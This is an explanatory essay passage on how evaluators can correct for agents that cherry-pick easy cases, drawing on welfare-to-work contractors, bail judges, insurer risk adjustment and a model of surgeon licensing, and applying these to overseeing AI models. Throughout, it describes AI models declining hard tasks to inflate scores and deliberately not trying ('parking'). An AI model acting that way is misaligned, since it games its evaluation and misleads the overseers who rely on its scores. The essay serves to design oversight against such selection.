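The government's own evaluation nevertheless found that contractors were favouring easy clients and neglecting hard ones. One subcontractor described a traffic-light system in which "green" clients had to come in once or twice a week, while "red" ones might get a phone call once a month. Contractors also sorted clients by their own methods instead of using the nine groups, which suggests that they could see differences in difficulty that the payments did not reflect. Carter and Whitworth propose groups based on a statistical prediction of who will find work. Those groups would fit recorded difficulty better, but contractors could still neglect clients whose problems were not on record.

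If every success is worth the same, an evaluator should want agents to concentrate their effort where it will produce the most successes. In the Work Programme, concentrating effort this way defeated the purpose, because the government wanted to narrow the gap between clients who were easy to help and those who were not. An evaluator with that aim has to pay more for success on hard cases, and so needs to know which cases are hard.

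### Giving a sample of cases to a second agent

Random assignment is impractical where agents have good reasons to decline work. If the evaluator lets agents choose instead, it sees results only for the cases they accept. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on release only if the judge releases them.

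Statistical correction alone is of limited use when the person choosing cases sees more than the records show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for that situation. Its exact answers require that acceptance be unrelated to the result among cases with the same recorded features, and residual selection violates that condition.

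The evaluator can fill in the missing results by giving a random sample of accepted and declined cases to a second agent, which must attempt them all. In the group of tasks rated at 60%, an agent accepts the half with an 80% success rate and scores +20. A second agent of average skill then tries 100 of the accepted tasks and 100 of the declined ones. It solves about 80 of the accepted tasks and 40 of the declined ones, and this 40-point difference shows that the first agent selected the easier tasks.

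The second agent's results on the accepted tasks also give a fairer score. An agent's expected result on a task, relative to the risk model's prediction, is d + a, where d is the risk model's error about the task and a is the agent's own advantage over the average agent. When two agents attempt the same task, d cancels:

(d + a₁) − (d + a₂) = a₁ − a₂.

Here both agents solve 80% of the accepted tasks, so the first agent has no lead and its +20 disappears. If it had solved 88%, it would have led by 8 points, all due to better work on the tasks it chose.

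Whether the second agent is a fair guide depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a model declines tasks in an old programming language. It would solve 30% of them, and most other models would solve 60%. A second copy of the model solves 30%, which correctly predicts how the first would have done but makes the tasks look hard. A different model solves 60%, which shows that the tasks were ordinary and handing them over was legitimate. An evaluator who suspects an agent is dodging work needs both comparisons.

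The second agent should start from the same files and tools, without notes from the first attempt. The first agent must not know which tasks the evaluator will sample, or it could choose honestly only on those. Re-running can also reveal parking. If a copy with a generous computing budget solves many of the tasks the first agent failed, the first agent probably didn't try very hard.

If the second agent costs as much to run as the first, sampling 5% of tasks adds about 5% to the bill. Subtler selection costs more to detect because it takes more tasks. A few dozen are enough to show a large difference like the one above. If the agent knows only enough to explain an extra 1% of the variance, its accepted and declined tasks differ by about 8 points, and the evaluator needs roughly 600 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

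Nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient. Braverman and Chassang consider a version that might suit insurance, in which the government takes back a random fraction of a private plan's enrollees and observes what they cost. They expect patients to object. The government might also misstate its own costs to reduce what it owed the plan.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid re-running cases by comparing agents that decline different shares of them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers used this method with bail judges. Courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so the people a lenient judge releases include some whom a strict judge would have jailed. Suppose one AI model accepts 50% of randomly assigned tasks and averages 4 points above prediction on them, while an equally skilled model accepts 90% and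 averages 1 point above. If both rank tasks in the same order, the second model averaged (0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 4)/0.4 = −2.75 points relative to prediction on the extra 40%, so the stricter model was declining tasks that were harder than they looked. Models with different strengths will not rank tasks in the same order, so this calculation does not hold for them.

### Correcting payments after the cases are chosen

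Braverman and Chassang designed their scheme for a government that pays a private insurer a set amount per patient. Any formula fixed in advance leaves the insurer something to exploit, because a simple formula groups patients whose costs differ and a detailed one has too few records of each type. Thirty yes-or-no features produce over a billion combinations, but Medicare has only tens of millions of members. Braverman and Chassang's upper limit on the loss from a detailed formula is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of past patients per type, so halving the limit requires four times as many records.

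They therefore keep a simple formula as the baseline, using only features that bear on which insurer can provide care more cheaply. Once the insurer has enrolled its members, the government adds a correction for each group of patients with the same baseline payment. Two numbers are needed for every detailed type within the group:

s = (type's share of the insurer's members ÷ type's share of the population) − 1

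r = type's average cost in held-out records − baseline payment.

The held-out records are costs from the government's own plan that the insurer has not seen. The correction per member is the average of s × r over all types, weighted by how common each type is in the population, which equals the covariance between over-selection (s) and residual cost (r).

Suppose the baseline payment is 10, in thousands of dollars, and there are two equally common types. The insurer enrols only the cheaper one.

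| | Costly type | Cheap type |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in held-out records | 12 | 8 |
| Residual, r | +2 | −2 |
| Share of population | 50% | 50% |
| Share of insurer's members | 0% | 100% |
| Over-selection, s | −1 | +1 |
| s × r | −2 | −2 |

The correction is −2 per member, which offsets the 2 the insurer gained by choosing people who cost 8 when the baseline was 10. If three-quarters of its members were the cheap type, its gain would be 1 and the correction −1. If its membership were representative, s would be zero for both types and there would be no correction.

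An insurer that provides better value keeps its profit. Suppose it can treat either type for 1 less than the government can. If it enrols only the cheap type, it receives 8 per member and spends 7. If it enrols both types equally, it receives 10 per member and spends an average of 9 (11 on one type and 7 on the other). It earns 1 per member either way, so it has no reason to prefer one type.

The correction works even when the data are too sparse for a detailed formula. The held-out records may contain only one patient of a given type, and that patient may have been unusually expensive. But the insurer could not know this when it was recruiting, so the errors average out over many types. If it could see the records first, it would recruit more patients of the types whose held-out patients had been unusually expensive and collect a bonus for costs it would never have to pay. Braverman and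 Chassang therefore suggest that the government publish the records in encrypted form before enrolment and release the key afterwards.

The government could also be tempted to cheat by understating its costs. An insurer can protect itself by enrolling a representative mix of people, because false values of r make no difference when every s is zero.

If patients can change plans, an insurer might neglect its members until they fall ill and leave. To discourage this, an extended version of the scheme makes the insurer pay when a patient returns to the government's plan sicker than expected. The baseline payment depends on the patient's condition at enrolment, so the insurer earns nothing by recording extra diagnoses later. If plans differ in quality, the government also has to put a money value on health outcomes, including death.

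The main weakness is that the types have to include whatever the insurer uses to select people. If it recruits people who look fit in person, and nothing in their records reflects this, s and the correction both stay at zero. The scheme can handle an agent that knows better than the evaluator what the records imply, but not one that has seen something the records leave out.

The scheme also needs a lot of data if the government doesn't know which features are legitimate and lets the insurer choose them. For a rule that splits patients into two groups using up to ten features, 48 million representative records give an upper limit on the government's loss of about 0.8% of the largest possible cost per patient. With 10,000 records, the limit is 38%. Actual losses might be far smaller. Braverman and Chassang prove these results in a model and do not test the scheme on real insurance data.

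### Held-out data for an AI model

For an AI model, other agents' results on a random sample of tasks could serve as held-out data, if the overseer keeps those results from the model until it has chosen its tasks. Defining a type of task is difficult, because two programming projects are rarely as alike as two patients with the same age and illnesses.

If every task is its own type, the formula simplifies. Let k be 1 for a task the model accepts and 0 for one it declines. Then s is k/Pr(k = 1) − 1, and the correction becomes

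Cov(k, r)/Pr(k = 1),

where r is now the second agent's observed-minus-expected result on the task. For a score, where high values are good, the overseer subtracts this amount. It is the same expression that gave the average score of the cases an agent keeps, so on tasks that never recur, Braverman and Chassang's scheme amounts to giving a sample to a second agent. This version even covers facts missing from the records, because the second agent runs into them too.

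An overseer could avoid running new attempts by grouping similar tasks and using other agents' past results on each group, but the model could still pick the easier tasks within a group. An overseer who uses the correction in training needs fresh held-out results for each round. Reusing the same results to set the reward may teach the model which tasks happened to go badly for the second agent, just as an insurer could exploit records it had seen.

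### Varying how much results count

Fong assumes that surgeons will always be able to select patients and asks how an evaluator can limit the harm. In the model, each surgeon is either good or bad and knows which, and bad surgeons improve their results more than good ones do by avoiding risky patients. The evaluator can let a surgeon continue, revoke the surgeon's licence or grant tenure, which means promising never to revoke it, but cannot pay bonuses.

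A running score between 0 and 1 sums up the surgeon's past results and represents how secure the surgeon's future is. The evaluator chooses how far each new result moves the score, which Fong calls its sensitivity. If avoiding risky patients improves results by k and costs the surgeon ζ in lost work or satisfaction, the surgeon does it when

sensitivity × k > ζ.

The evaluator can therefore stop selection by giving results less weight, but it then learns more slowly which surgeons are good. The best rule for good surgeons typically has four regions. The boundaries here come from Fong's main numerical example.

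| Score | Effect of new results | Good surgeon's behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, licence revoked | Stops operating | Removes surgeons whose results stay poor |
| 0 to about 0.2 | Large | Avoids risky patients | The evaluator urgently needs to tell good surgeons from bad |
| About 0.2 to 1 | Small | Accepts risky patients | Past results are good enough that treating these patients matters more than learning faster |
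| 1 | None, tenure | Accepts risky patients | The surgeon's future is already as secure as it can be |

The good surgeon in the model cares only about patients but still avoids risky ones when the score is low, because losing the licence would deprive future patients of a good surgeon. Bad surgeons get a separate rule, under which results always count just enough to make them avoid risky patients until they win tenure. This helps patients because the model assumes that anyone a bad surgeon turns away has better options.

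In the main example, half the surgeons are good, and they start with a score of about 0.64, well inside the region where results matter little. The rules remove 42% of the harm patients would suffer without any evaluation. Harm is measured against an ideal in which the evaluator knows who is good and dictates whom they treat. The figure rises to 64% if bad surgeons cannot match good ones even by avoiding risky patients. It falls to about 22% if avoiding risky patients is a small sacrifice for good surgeons and a large one for bad surgeons. These figures are illustrations, not estimates from real surgeons.

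The evaluator needs no information about individual patients beyond their results, but it must know how much selection improves results and how much it burdens each kind of surgeon. It must also stick to the rules it sets. Once a surgeon has chosen the rule meant for good surgeons, both the surgeon and the evaluator would prefer immediate tenure, but if surgeons expected that, bad ones would choose the same rule. The best rule also keeps scores private until a surgeon loses the licence, unlike a published report card.

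A surgeon who turns patients away gives something up, but an AI model may lose nothing by declining a task, so ζ may be zero. Under the condition for selecting, any sensitivity above zero then rewards selection. An overseer who wanted to use the rule would first have to penalize the model for opting out. The penalty would deter selection only where it exceeded the gain from selecting, so a smaller penalty would be enough if results counted for less.

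### One-off tasks with delayed results

When attempts at the same task are compared with each other, an agent gains nothing from foreseeing how hard the task is. But a long project for a real user happens only once, so there is no second attempt to compare it with, and its result may not be clear for months. The four methods differ in how well they work under these conditions.

| Method | One-off tasks | Delayed results | What it leaves |
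|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, all cases counted | Needs no earlier results | Scores arrive late, but the agent still cannot choose its cases | Uneven effort |
| Second agent | Needs a copy of the task, or permission to divert it | The comparison arrives late | Differences between the two agents' strengths |
| Braverman and Chassang's correction | Becomes the same as using a second agent | Final payment has to wait | Selection within a type, where tasks do fall into types |
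| Fong's rule | Needs a long series of tasks by the same agent | The score moves slowly | Selection by agents with low scores |

Fong's rule is the least suited to AI models. A surgeon's career lasts decades, but a developer may replace a model before most of its projects have produced results. A promise of tenure also gives little incentive to a model that its owner keeps retraining.

Random assignment is the most reliable of the four methods because it needs neither past results nor a second attempt. On long projects, though, the agent often has a good reason to hand work over, and counting every handover as a failure would discourage that. The overseer can instead count the project's final result minus the cost of whoever finishes it.

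Re-running a long project is expensive, and the user will react only to the version they receive. The overseer can avoid both problems by diverting projects, much as Braverman and Chassang imagined diverting patients. The model first decides which projects to accept. Before it starts work, the overseer sends a second agent a random tenth of the accepted projects and all of those the model declined. Each project is done only once, and its user judges the work they receive. People may object less to a change of software than to a change of health insurer.

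Suppose the model accepts 700 of 1,000 projects each quarter, and the second agent receives 70 of those plus the 300 that the model declined. With success rates near 60%, the overseer could reliably detect a difference between the two groups of at least about 18 points from one quarter's results, or at least about 9 points from a full year's. It would then have to wait for the last projects to produce results, and by then it may be using a different model.

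Diverting projects at the start cannot show what the model learns later. If a model accepts a project, works on it for two days and then gives up, it bases that decision on information the second agent never had. The overseer therefore still has to include abandoned projects in the model's score.
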